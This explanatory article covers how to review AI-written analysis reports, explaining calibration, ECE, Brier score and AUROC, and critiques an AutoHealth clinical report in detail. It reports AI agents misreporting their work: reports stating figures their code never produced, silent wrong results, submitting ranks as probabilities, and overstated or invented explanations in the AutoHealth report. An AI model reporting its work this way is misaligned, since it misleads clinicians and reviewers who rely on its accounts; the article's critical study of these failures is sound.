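# Human review of AI-generated analysis reports: when to trust them and where to check

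## What AI-written analysis reports contain and what a reader must decide

In an AI-written analysis report, an AI system answers a question using its own analysis. A person types a request in plain language. The system, called an *analysis agent*, finds the data or documents, decides how to analyze them, runs the analysis, and writes up the result in text, tables and charts, often with citations. The agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces both the steps of the analysis and the prose.

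Until recently, these reports were for specialists. OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (September 2026) introduced a data agent for ordinary office staff, who can ask why sales slowed down or where spending is rising and get an interactive dashboard without writing a query. Many readers of such a dashboard could not have done the analysis themselves, so they cannot easily tell whether the agent did it well. The *reviewer* is the person who checks all or part of a report before anyone acts on it, and is often the reader.

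### From request to report

Analysis agents come in two types. A data-analysis agent runs code on a dataset. A deep research agent searches for documents, mostly on the web, and summarises what it finds.

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a data-analysis agent into five stages: perception, planning, execution, verification and repair. The agent moves back and forth between them as results come in. In an example from *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), OpenAI staff gave their agent a set of New York taxi trips and asked which pairs of pickup and drop-off areas had the largest gap between typical and worst-case travel times. The agent inspects the tables, plans a calculation, writes queries in the database language SQL and runs them. If a query returns no rows, the agent looks for a faulty filter or a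 faulty match between tables and tries again. Then it writes up the findings.

The request did not define "worst-case", though, and the agent's plan used the 95th percentile, the time that only one trip in twenty exceeds. Another cut-off could put different areas at the top. Agents often fill such gaps with assumptions. Asked about business growth with no dates given, the same agent may assume the last seven days or the last 30. Xu and colleagues have it list its assumptions and steps beside each answer, with links to the query results. Not every system does this. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman and Bhuiyan, 2025) surveyed 45 systems and found that over 90% lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms, though the survey is more than a year old and the products have changed since.

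Deep research agents work in a loop that *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) sums up as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. Their tools can be very simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which one tool returns search results with titles and snippets, and another returns the text of a chosen page. The agent collects pages until it has enough, then writes.

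In some systems, the component that writes the report never opens the source pages. The system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines has a planner, several "researcher" agents that each produce a one-page note, and a numbered list of web addresses. The writer works from the plan, the notes and the list, and may also draw on the title of a listed page. A sentence in the report can therefore be a paraphrase of a paraphrase, and a misreading in one note carries into the report.

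The two types overlap in practice, and one report may well contain both. OpenAI's deep research agent can run Python code and draw graphs, and OpenAI's data agents can read company documents.

### Three kinds of claim

A *claim* is one statement in a report that a person can check and find right or wrong. Suppose that an online furniture shop asks an agent about its deliveries, and the report contains these three:

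- Order 4471 will arrive late (probability 80%).
- Deliveries have taken two days longer since the shop changed courier in March.
- The courier's terms promise a refund for any parcel more than five days late.

The sentence about order 4471 is a prediction about a single case. The one about the change of courier is a conclusion from a dataset, and the one about refunds is a statement from a source. All three may appear in the same paragraph and in the same tone, but they can be wrong for different reasons and need different checks.

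Reading the prediction more carefully cannot show whether it is right. The shop can wait for the outcome, which takes almost no effort but comes too late to help this customer. Or someone who knows the routes can look at the order and form a separate judgement, which takes that person's time on every case. Even the outcome is weak evidence about the prediction. If the parcel comes on time, the 80% may still have been sound, because one in five such orders should arrive on time. A fair test needs many past orders with known outcomes, and the effort lies in getting those outcomes right. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on document work of the kind that financial firms do and found a mistake in its own answer key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check had passed, and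 the error was found only because one result looked implausible.

The conclusion about the courier depends on choices that the sentence does not show, such as whether delivery time runs from the order or from dispatch, and whether the agent left out cancelled orders. OpenAI's *Using the Data plugin in ChatGPT Work and Codex* tells users not to rely on a result until they have looked at where the data came from, which dates it covers, what the agent filtered out and how it defined the measure. This takes minutes if the report lists these things. Redoing the analysis can take much longer. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that a finance analyst at OpenAI used to spend hours comparing revenue across regions and customer groups by hand.

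A rerun also needs material that developers often don't release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at 24 working research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A successful rerun shows only that the same choices give the same answer. As Zhou and colleagues point out, most analysis tasks don't have one correct method, so a second competent analyst might choose differently and reach another conclusion.

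To check the claim about refunds, the reviewer opens the courier's terms, finds the clause and compares the two, which takes a few minutes when the citation is exact. Claims in a technical report are much harder to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that one deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable claims and that a single difficult one can take an expert hours. Checking the paper's own collection of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours over several rounds, or about 25 minutes a claim. Even in their own specialties, the experts working alone judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims correctly.

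Checking with software is far cheaper. In the same study, the cost ranged from $0.18 a claim for a checker that was right 69.1% of the time to $1.16 for one that was right 83.4% of the time. Both used a model that is now well behind the best. Even when a source supports a claim, it may be out of date or disputed, and comparing the sentence with its citation won't reveal that.

### Accept, check or reject

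The reader can accept each claim and act on it as it stands, spend time or money checking it first, or reject it and leave it out of the decision. Rejecting a claim is often sensible when checking it would take a lot of time or money and little depends on it.

Checking every claim in a report is rarely possible. At 25 minutes a claim, a report with 200 claims would take about 85 hours to check. Producing one takes 5 to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Tools for reviewers narrow the gap somewhat. In an experiment in *FactReview* (2026), students with reviewing experience spent 95.6 minutes on a scientific paper unaided and found 5.6 of its known problems on average. With a checking tool, they spent 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. Even with such a tool, someone still has to spend time on every document.

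Most readers check a few claims and hope that the rest are like them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a report with 40 claims, two of them false. A reader who checks five at random will find no errors about three times in four. Longer reports require more checks. If half of all reports are entirely sound and the others contain two false claims each, a reader who wants to be 80% sure that a report is sound must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. The model assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so real checks provide less assurance.

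How sure a reader needs to be depends on what is at stake. Bańka and Chudziak compare the gain from acting on a sound report with the loss from acting on an unsound one. If the loss is nine times the gain, the reader should be at least 90% sure before accepting the report. The same reasoning works for a single claim. An unnecessary apology for order 4471 would do the furniture shop little harm, but the shop should be much surer before it cancels the courier's contract.

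### Why fluent writing and tidy charts are no evidence

How a report reads doesn't show whether its claims hold, though readers with little time may be tempted to rely on it. The writing was some guide when people produced it. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that a plausible scientific paper used to take expertise, labour and time, so the effort served as a rough filter. AI removes most of that effort but doesn't reduce the effort of checking by as much. To find out whether a claim holds, a reader still has to find the evidence for it, work out the unstated assumptions, and see whether the evidence supports it.

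A feature of a report is evidence for a claim only if it appears with correct claims more often than with incorrect ones. Smooth prose and neat charts are therefore not evidence, because language models write just as smoothly about incorrect claims and charting software draws wrong numbers just as neatly.

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in data analysis. They ran DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that checks its own work as it goes, on 1,054 tasks and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of those runs, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result with no sign of failure. One task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent didn't specify which rows belonged together, so the software paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. In another case, an agent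 lost a whole year of data while combining tables, again with no error message.

The share of finished-looking results that are wrong matters more to a reader. It was 41.8% for DS-STAR and fell to 28.1% with a system that Yan and colleagues built to catch such errors. The tasks were hard and the model was not among the strongest, so everyday rates may be lower, but these errors stay hidden in the same way however often they occur.

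AI-written reports sometimes include numbers that were never calculated. *DSAEval* (2026) describes agents whose final reports gave specific accuracy figures and model settings that their code had never produced.

Overall quality scores do not separate good reports from bad ones very well either. Yu and colleagues compared two deep research systems on 100 tasks each. An AI judge found no reasoning or sourcing errors in 44 runs of one system and only 13 of the other, yet their report-quality scores were 0.54 and 0.48. The error counts are approximate because they come from an AI judge, but a reader who saw only the scores would be unlikely to guess how much the two systems differed. Errors of these kinds have also appeared in published reports, which are discussed in a later section.

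Bad presentation can still count against a report, even though good presentation isn't evidence that the analysis is correct. For example, a pie chart that adds up to 130% is wrong whatever the explanation.

### Confidence, and how to judge it

A more useful guide would be a number that is higher for claims that are more likely to be right. Some agents supply such a number, including AutoHealth, whose reports state when to trust its predictions (see the next section). *Confidence* is the probability a system assigns to its own prediction or claim being right. Its meaning is clear for order 4471 but less clear for a conclusion drawn from a dataset. For such conclusions, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) has an agent imagine redoing the analysis 100 times with slightly different reasonable choices and estimate how often the answer would come out more positive.

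Stated confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the share of cases that turn out right. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should come true. When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it listed weak calibration among the agent's limitations and wrote that the agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

Good calibration alone does not help a reader choose what to check. Suppose one in ten of the shop's orders arrives late, and the system predicts "on time" for every order with 90% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which orders need attention. It lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One common measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would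 average 50%. When Ahuja had AI tools summarise real public filings, the average was 52%, so the stated confidence was almost useless for that task.

When a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones well enough, the reader can divide the work with it. In *selective prediction*, the system answers only where its confidence passes a threshold, and a person handles the rest. The share the system answers is its *coverage*. In Ahuja's study, a reviewer had to check 100% of the output from a tool that stated no confidence, because there was no basis for skipping anything. When the tools had to cite passages and state their confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, with a target of at most 1% errors left in the output. Three of the 20 setups missed that target.

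Ahuja chose the threshold on half of the cases and measured these figures on the other half. Cases that developers set aside for testing, and do not use to build or adjust a system, form a *held-out test set*. Without one, a system can look better than it is, like a student who has seen the exam questions. If Ahuja had chosen the threshold with the errors already known, the share left for review would have been 40%.

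Even a held-out test measures accuracy only on cases like those in it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data people test a system on and the data they later use it on. Most of Ahuja's test documents were synthetic, with no scanning faults or garbled tables, and Ahuja expects worse results on real paperwork. The furniture shop might test its delivery predictions on orders from April and find that its 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. In December, when the roads are icy and the warehouse is full of temporary staff, the report will still show 80% next to an order, but the true figure may be 60%.

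## How an agent writes a report that says when to trust its predictions

AutoHealth, which came out in February 2026, is an agent that analyzes health data. Given patient records and something to predict, such as which patients have a lung disease, it trains a prediction model, measures the uncertainty of each prediction, and writes a report for clinicians, all without human intervention. The report includes advice on which predictions to act on and which to pass to a person.

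The model's output for one patient is a prediction about a single case, like the 80% beside order 4471. The advice about when to trust such predictions is a conclusion from a dataset, because it is based on the model's results for a group of test patients. The advice can be wrong even when most of the predictions are right.

### Five agents and a loop

AutoHealth divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The Data-Agent writes and runs short programs to find out what the data contain, how many cases of each kind there are, and what is missing. The Design-Agent uses these findings to draft a plan for training a model, raises five to eight objections to the draft, and revises it. The Coding-Agent carries out the plan in a few steps, fixing errors in each step before starting the next. It then reviews the results, with help from a model that can read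 charts, and lists possible improvements.

The Meta-Agent decides whether to run another round and which step to start from. The next round starts with data exploration if that missed something, with the plan if the choice of model was poor, or with the code if only the code broke. In the developers' tests, the loop ran for at most five rounds. The Report-Agent then writes up the last round, even if an earlier one scored better.

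The developers instruct the Data-Agent not to look for records that appear in both the training data and the test data. Such overlap is a form of *data leakage*, which can let the model score well by memorizing patients it has already seen. The developers expect the later check of the results to help catch leakage, but results and charts can show at most a suspiciously high score, not which patients appear twice.

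### Uncertainty as a goal beside accuracy

Agents that build prediction models usually optimize one score, such as accuracy. AutoHealth also aims for good uncertainty estimates, so it gives its Design-Agent a list of methods for producing them, and the agent chooses both a model and a method. *Uncertainty* here is the opposite of confidence, and is high when the model gives several answers about the same probability.

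Making reliable probabilities an explicit goal seems to matter a great deal. In *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), four agents built medical prediction models from task descriptions that named only a main score. Two of the agents, Codex and Autoresearch, beat simple models with fixed settings on that score, but their probabilities were much worse. Their average calibration errors were 0.086 and 0.075, against 0.027 for the simple models. In some runs, an agent submitted each patient's place in the risk ranking as if it were a probability. This did not lower its main score, which rewards a correct ranking.

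Zhou and colleagues then added calibration to the stated goal on a diabetes task. The average error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, the models ranked patients about as well as before, and no agent presented ranks as probabilities. This was only one task with three runs per agent, but the change is large and the mechanism is clear.

AutoHealth's developers also specified how the results should look. Every plan must include charts showing the uncertainty of individual cases, a comparison of correct and incorrect predictions, and how performance changes as the most uncertain cases are removed. For classification tasks, the stated purpose of the comparison is to demonstrate that "uncertainty can distinguish between correct and incorrect predictions". The developers wrote that claim before AutoHealth was given any of the data, and it will be false for some datasets.

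### How the advice gets into the report

The Report-Agent follows a fixed three-part outline covering the data, the model and its performance, and the uncertainty. Under its instructions, it must use practical language, as in a guide for doctors, and must not invent values. Where information is missing, it should write "Not Provided". The uncertainty part must include guidance on when to trust the model and when to ask for human review.

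So every AutoHealth report should contain guidance on when to trust the predictions, whatever the tests found. The instructions don't cover the case where the test was too small to support any guidance, so its presence doesn't show that the results justified it.

The Report-Agent also relies on secondhand evidence when it writes the part on uncertainty. It receives a set of figures and the chart-reading model's description of the charts. If that description exaggerates a difference between two curves, the exaggeration can pass into the report, much as a misread note can in deep research.

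### The test on 17 health tasks

The developers tested AutoHealth on 17 tasks, mostly from public collections and competitions. The tasks include recognising smokers from health-check results, finding melanoma in photographs of skin, detecting seizures in brain recordings and forecasting Covid-19 cases. The developers compared AutoHealth with two data-science agents (DS-Agent and AutoML-Agent), the general programming agent Claude Code, and a language model whose code a person ran by hand. All of them used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 by default.

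| System | Tasks with a working model | Tasks with an uncertainty estimate | Average prediction score | Average uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHealth | 100% | 100% | 0.747 | 0.613 |
| Claude Code | 100% | 100% | 0.578 | 0.408 |
| AutoML-Agent | 64.7% | 0% | 0.384 | 0 |
| DS-Agent | 47.1% | 0% | 0.308 | 0 |
| Language model alone | 35.3% | 11.8% | 0.218 | 0.060 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and a failure counts as 0. An uncertainty estimate counts as a success if the system produces one at all, however poor it is. Claude Code produced one every time the prompt asked for it, so five specialised agents aren't needed just to produce an estimate. Any advantage AutoHealth has must be in the quality of its estimates.

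AutoHealth had the better uncertainty score on 13 of the 17 tasks. Claude Code did better on abnormal heartbeats (task 9), gestures (task 10), seizures (task 11) and drug interactions (task 17). The gap was wide on heartbeats, where the calibration error was 0.023 for Claude Code and 0.097 for AutoHealth.

The developers report an overall lead of 50.2% in uncertainty estimation, but this figure is hard to interpret. They convert each error *s* into a score of 0.1 / (0.1 + *s*), so that an error of 0.1 becomes 0.5, and then average the scores over three different measures of error. A score 50.2% higher doesn't mean that the stated probabilities were off by half as much. The developers also ran each method three times and reported only the best result. A single run of AutoHealth will probably do worse, and the published averages don't show how much worse.

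Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. AutoHealth's two averages are 0.747 and 0.613 in the main text and the tables, but 0.731 and 0.602 in the appendix's commentary. The average that combines prediction and uncertainty is 0.667 in the text and 0.680 in the table, and the stated lead of 37.9% matches only the table. According to the text, AutoHealth came first on 16 of 17 tasks, but the table of combined scores shows 15, because Claude Code was ahead on task 9 and, narrowly, on task 11. On prediction alone, another system beat AutoHealth on five tasks. AutoHealth has the best averages whichever figures one uses, but the results are less clear-cut than the abstract's summary of them.

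In an *ablation*, the developers also removed parts of AutoHealth to see what each contributed. When the Coding-Agent no longer worked in separate steps, the success rate fell from 100% to 70.6%. Without data exploration as well, it fell to 41.2%. The developers tested the effect on uncertainty using only the five tasks with data in tables, where AutoHealth's average uncertainty score was 0.819. The score dropped to 0.733 without the prepared list of methods and to 0.650 without the chart-assisted review of results, while Claude Code scored 0.403. These five tasks included none of the four on which Claude Code did better, so the ablation can't explain why AutoHealth's estimates were weaker on those four.

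The comparison also predates newer general agents, which may well have narrowed AutoHealth's lead in prediction. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), such agents had to build models for 11 clinical prediction tasks. Every agent matched the reference solutions on at least 7 of them, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11. However, the tasks differ from AutoHealth's, and matching a reference solution doesn't mean the prediction problem is solved. AutoHealth's lead in estimating uncertainty is harder to judge because, according to a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, *HealthAgentBench* doesn't report calibration.

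### A respiratory report, read as a reviewer would

The developers printed one complete report, on task 15. AutoHealth produced it in just over three hours for 4.2 yuan (about 60 US cents). The data cover 546 people, with recordings of a cough and a spoken vowel, plus age, smoking history and symptoms. The task was to sort them into healthy, diseased and chronic. These groups appear in the report as Class 0, Class 1 and Class 2, with no key to which is which, so a clinician can't tell from it what a "Class 2" patient has.

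AutoHealth trained on 437 people, used 54 to choose between versions of the model (the validation set), and kept 55 for the final test. It built three slightly different neural networks and averaged their probabilities. It gave rarer classes extra weight in training, which can distort the probabilities. In *Auto-MD-bench*, runs that made this kind of adjustment had an average calibration error of 0.160 without a later correction and 0.008 with one. AutoHealth made a correction by rescaling the probabilities, but didn't report which patients it used to set the scale.

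For each patient, AutoHealth then calculated the *entropy* of the three probabilities, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which measures how spread out they are. Probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% give an entropy of 0.23, while 40%, 35% and 25% give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so if the model gives a high probability to a wrong prediction, the calculated uncertainty will still be low.

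The model was right for 47 of the 55 patients in the test set (85.45%). With so few patients, its accuracy on similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92% (a 95% confidence interval). A calibration score from the same patients is even less reliable, as the next section explains.

The report recommends that the clinic act on predictions with low uncertainty and send those with high uncertainty to a clinician. It also recommends sending every Class 2 prediction to a clinician.

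**The evidence for acting on low uncertainty.** AutoHealth found that the 8 wrong predictions had higher uncertainty on average than the 47 right ones. Its claims about uncertainty grow stronger through the report, without any new measurement to support them. In the text, wrong predictions "tend to have" higher uncertainty. In the chart caption, there is a "clear separation", which means that uncertainty "can reliably flag" likely errors. In the recommendations, the clinic can act on low-uncertainty predictions "with confidence".

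The eight errors can have a higher average uncertainty even if several of them have low uncertainty. If five were very uncertain and three were not, the average would still be clearly higher, and the clinic would act on three wrong diagnoses. A clinician needs to know how many of the eight fall below the cut-off, but the report can't give that number because it doesn't set a cut-off. It includes a curve and leaves the choice to the reader, with the example that setting aside the most uncertain 20% could improve accuracy on the rest (a later section covers the result).

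The Report-Agent wrote that the model had trouble with Class 2 because it was "the smallest class". By the report's own count, the smallest was Class 0, with 113 people in the training data, compared with 141 in Class 2 and 183 in Class 1. AutoHealth's training code correctly gave Class 0 the most weight. The error is in the report's text, where the Report-Agent gave a familiar explanation that nobody had tested. A hospital that acted on it could waste money recruiting more Class 2 patients.

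The rule about Class 2 sends patients to a clinician if the model predicts that class. The report says the model mistakenly puts several Class 2 patients in Class 1. The rule misses these patients, whom it seems meant to catch, unless their uncertainty is high. It does catch patients whom the model wrongly puts in Class 2, but the report doesn't describe that as the main problem.

The rule also creates a lot of work for clinicians. If the model predicts Class 2 about as often as it occurs in the training data, those predictions alone send about a third of all patients to a clinician. Adding the most uncertain fifth could raise the share to just over half. The report describes this as a balance between efficiency and safety but doesn't estimate the workload.

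**Claims about other patients.** The report's abstract calls the test score "strong generalization", but all 55 test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients. Zhou and colleagues list AutoHealth's benchmark as reporting calibration but no external validation, meaning no test on patients from another hospital, group or period. Results could be quite different at a clinic with different microphones or older patients.

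The report also has two smaller faults. It gives a point-biserial correlation between age and disease, which requires one variable to have two values, but disease here has three and age has many. It also doesn't compare the model with a simpler method. In the training data, 84.7% of people in Class 1 had a history of wheezing, against 5.3% in Class 0, so a short rule based on wheezing and age might do fairly well without any recordings. A reviewer would want to see that comparison before a clinic starts recording coughs.

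A medical reader with no training in statistics could find the mistake about the smallest class, since the counts are in the same document. Finding the flaw in the Class 2 rule takes more thought but no extra data. But a reviewer needs a list of the 55 test patients, with their true class, predicted class and uncertainty, to check the advice on uncertainty. AutoHealth had this data when it drew the charts, and the table would fit on two pages.

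### Reports with a cut-off or with measured limits

Other systems fill some of these gaps. *OA-MAP* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that predicts whether knee arthritis will get worse. It calculates an uncertainty score from 0 to 1 for each patient and requests a clinician's review if the score is above a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

The score is the average of three numbers. The first measures how close the separate models for MRI scans, X-rays and clinical data are to their decision thresholds. The second measures how much these models disagree, and the third measures how poorly the medical literature supports the patterns they rely on. In the printed example, the patient's numbers are 0.78, 0.10 and 0.86, which average to 0.58, so the system flags the case.

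A reviewer can follow every step of this calculation, which is an improvement on a curve without a cut-off. But the calculation leaves out the score of 0.81 from the fourth model, which combines all the data and makes the final prediction. The report also prints a "complementary confidence" of 0.42, which is 1 minus 0.58. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a 42% chance that the prediction is right. The 0.5 cut-off is still a guess, because Chen and colleagues tested how well the models predict, on 100 people, but not whether cases above the cut-off are wrong more often than those below it.

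*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a model from a clinician's request in ordinary language and writes guidance on when not to use it. One model looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the chest, so a model can learn to spot the drain instead of the collapse. In its guidance, the agent warns against using the model for patients with a drain, because the model finds only 55% of cases in that group. The agent also rules out using it for children, because the training images came mostly from adults.

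These limits are easier to check and follow than an uncertainty score. A doctor can see whether a patient is a child or has a drain. But the limits only cover groups that someone thought to examine, and they don't help when the model is wrong about an ordinary adult.

The wording needs checking here as well. The default setting prioritises avoiding false alarms and finds only about 60% of cases. But according to the guidance, a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, which is a reason to prioritise finding cases instead. All six clinicians who tried the system agreed that it understood their goals, but they still wanted extensive testing on outside data before using its models on patients.

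## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match what happens

In its report on respiratory patients, described in the previous section, AutoHealth wrote that a prediction made with 80% confidence "is correct approximately 80% of the time". Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) printed the whole report in *AutoHealth*, so a reader can check that sentence against the figures beside it. To do that, the reader needs to know something about where the 80% comes from and how researchers measure calibration.

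### From a raw score to a probability

A neural network that sorts patients into three groups first produces a raw score, or *logit*, for each group, which can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which gives probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%.

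The probabilities a network gives to the possible answers always add up to 100%, but nothing in the calculation makes them match how often the network is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that large networks were often overconfident. Training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability, so once it classifies almost every training example correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. In one experiment, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the probabilities got worse.

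An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained models whose probabilities the system averages. For each class, the formula is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₘ) / *m*, where *m* is the number of models. AutoHealth used three. Suppose they give one patient these probabilities:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Network 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Network 3 | 75% | 5% | 20% |
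| Average | 75% | 14% | 11% |

Averaging the three networks' predictions gives a probability below the first network's 90% because the other two are less sure. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced this way of estimating uncertainty with ensembles, which had previously been used mainly to improve accuracy.

*Temperature scaling* adjusts the confidence of a whole model with a single number *T*, the temperature. Each probability *p* becomes *p*^(1/*T*), divided by the sum of these values over all classes. With *T* = 2, the square roots of the averages above are 0.866, 0.374 and 0.332, and dividing by their sum gives 55%, 24% and 21%. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do too.

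Developers choose the temperature *T* that gives the true answers the highest overall probability on labelled cases they didn't use for training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) warns that with few such cases, the model may happen to get all of them right, and the best fit then pushes its confidence towards 100%. One safeguard it suggests is to rule out temperatures below 1. If AutoHealth chose its temperature on the 54 patients in its validation set, a handful of wrong predictions largely determined it.

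Temperature scaling also changes the entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section. For the patient above, the entropy rises from 0.73 to 1.00, even though the patient hasn't changed. A clinic that uses an entropy cut-off therefore has to reset the cut-off whenever somebody refits the temperature.

The entropy of an average also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Two networks might both give 50% to each of two diseases, or one might give 95% to the first disease and the other 95% to the second. The average is 50% either way. In the first case, both predictions indicate that the data don't settle the question. In the second, the predictions conflict, perhaps because the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. AutoHealth's report names both kinds of uncertainty but shows only the total.

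### Measuring calibration on ten orders

Suppose the furniture shop's system predicts whether each of ten orders will arrive on time, and the shop later records whether each prediction was right.

| Order | Confidence | Prediction right? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | yes | 0.001 |
| 2 | 95% | yes | 0.003 |
| 3 | 92% | yes | 0.006 |
| 4 | 88% | no | 0.774 |
| 5 | 83% | yes | 0.029 |
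| 6 | 76% | yes | 0.058 |
| 7 | 72% | yes | 0.078 |
| 8 | 62% | no | 0.384 |
| 9 | 57% | no | 0.325 |
| 10 | 53% | yes | 0.221 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and the share of right predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. With bins 20 points wide, the ten orders fall into three:

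| Confidence | Orders | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 2 | 55% | 50% | 0.050 |
| 60–80% | 3 | 70% | 67% | 0.033 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 91% | 80% | 0.110 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.050 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.5 × 0.110 = 0.075. With bins 10 points wide, the same ten predictions have an ECE of 0.211, because each bin holds at most three predictions and the share that are right must be far from most confidence levels.

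The choice of bins has less effect on larger tests, but it can still change the result. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a large set of exam questions differed by about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model wrote its confidence as a number, nearly always one such as 90, 95 or 100, so a small change in the bins moved many answers at once.

The *Brier score*, which is calculated without bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The last column of the first table adds up to 1.88, so the score is 0.188. Order 4 accounts for 41% of it, because a confident mistake raises the score far more than a hesitant one.

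The Brier score for three classes is usually calculated by adding up the squared errors of all three probabilities, but some analysts average them instead. AutoHealth reported a Brier score of 0.2182 without stating which method it used. A model that gave every patient the class shares from the training data would score about 0.65 if the errors were summed and 0.22 if they were averaged. The reported score is therefore good if the errors were summed, but no better than that baseline if they were averaged. The accuracy of 85% makes summing much more likely, but AutoHealth should have stated the method.

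### Why calibration is not enough

A system that gives every order the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated without showing which ones to check. The Brier score penalises this, but ECE does not. The system was right about seven of the ten orders, so a flat 70% would have reduced its ECE to zero but raised its Brier score from 0.188 to 0.21. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) ranks the Brier score above ECE for this reason.

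The usual measure of discrimination is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each right prediction is paired with each wrong one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right prediction has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. If every order were given 70%, every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be 0.5.

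AUROC, in turn, doesn't measure calibration. If the system halved all its confidence figures, they would be far too low, but the AUROC would still be 0.71. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports calibration, AUROC and the Brier score, and uses the Brier score as the summary because it reflects what the other two measure. In medical papers, AUROC usually compares patients who had the outcome with patients who didn't, rather than right predictions with wrong ones.

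AutoHealth didn't calculate an AUROC for its uncertainty scores, though the calculation takes one line of code. Its 47 right and 8 wrong predictions make 376 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction to compare.

### Does 80% confidence mean 80% right?

AutoHealth based its claim about 80% confidence on an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0797, which it described as low. The test set had only 55 patients, so even the overall accuracy is uncertain (about 74% to 92%). The claim concerns only the patients whose predictions had about 80% confidence, and the report doesn't give the number of patients in that group. If there were ten and eight predictions were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Estimating it to within five percentage points either way would take about 250 patients at that confidence level alone.

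An average error of 0.08 is also compatible with a large error at 80% confidence. Suppose 11 of the 55 patients had 80% confidence and only half of those predictions were right, a gap of 0.30. If the gap for the other patients averaged 0.025, the ECE would still be 0.08. To detect such errors, Guo and colleagues describe a *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin. It would be 0.30 here, though it is even more sensitive to small bins than the ECE.

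An ECE of 0.08 does not show that the model is badly calibrated either. Suppose a model assigns five groups of 11 patients confidence levels of 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%, and each level is exactly right in the long run. In a test of this size, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.075 on average. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore get about the same result as AutoHealth, and so could a model with a serious fault at one confidence level. AutoHealth gave no margin of error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a way to calculate one for a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

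The data support a weaker claim, that the test found no large overall mismatch between confidence and accuracy but was too small to check any one confidence level. A *reliability diagram*, which plots accuracy against confidence bin by bin, would have made this obvious if it had included the number of patients in each bin.

### What happens at another hospital

A larger test would settle whether the probabilities are calibrated, but only for patients like those in the test. When a model is used at another hospital, its ranking of patients often holds up much better than its probabilities.

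Studies of such moves often report two numbers. The *calibration intercept* shows whether the stated risks are too high or too low overall. It should be 0, and a positive value means the real risks are higher than stated. The *calibration slope* should be 1. A lower value means the stated risks are too extreme, and a higher value means they are too close together.

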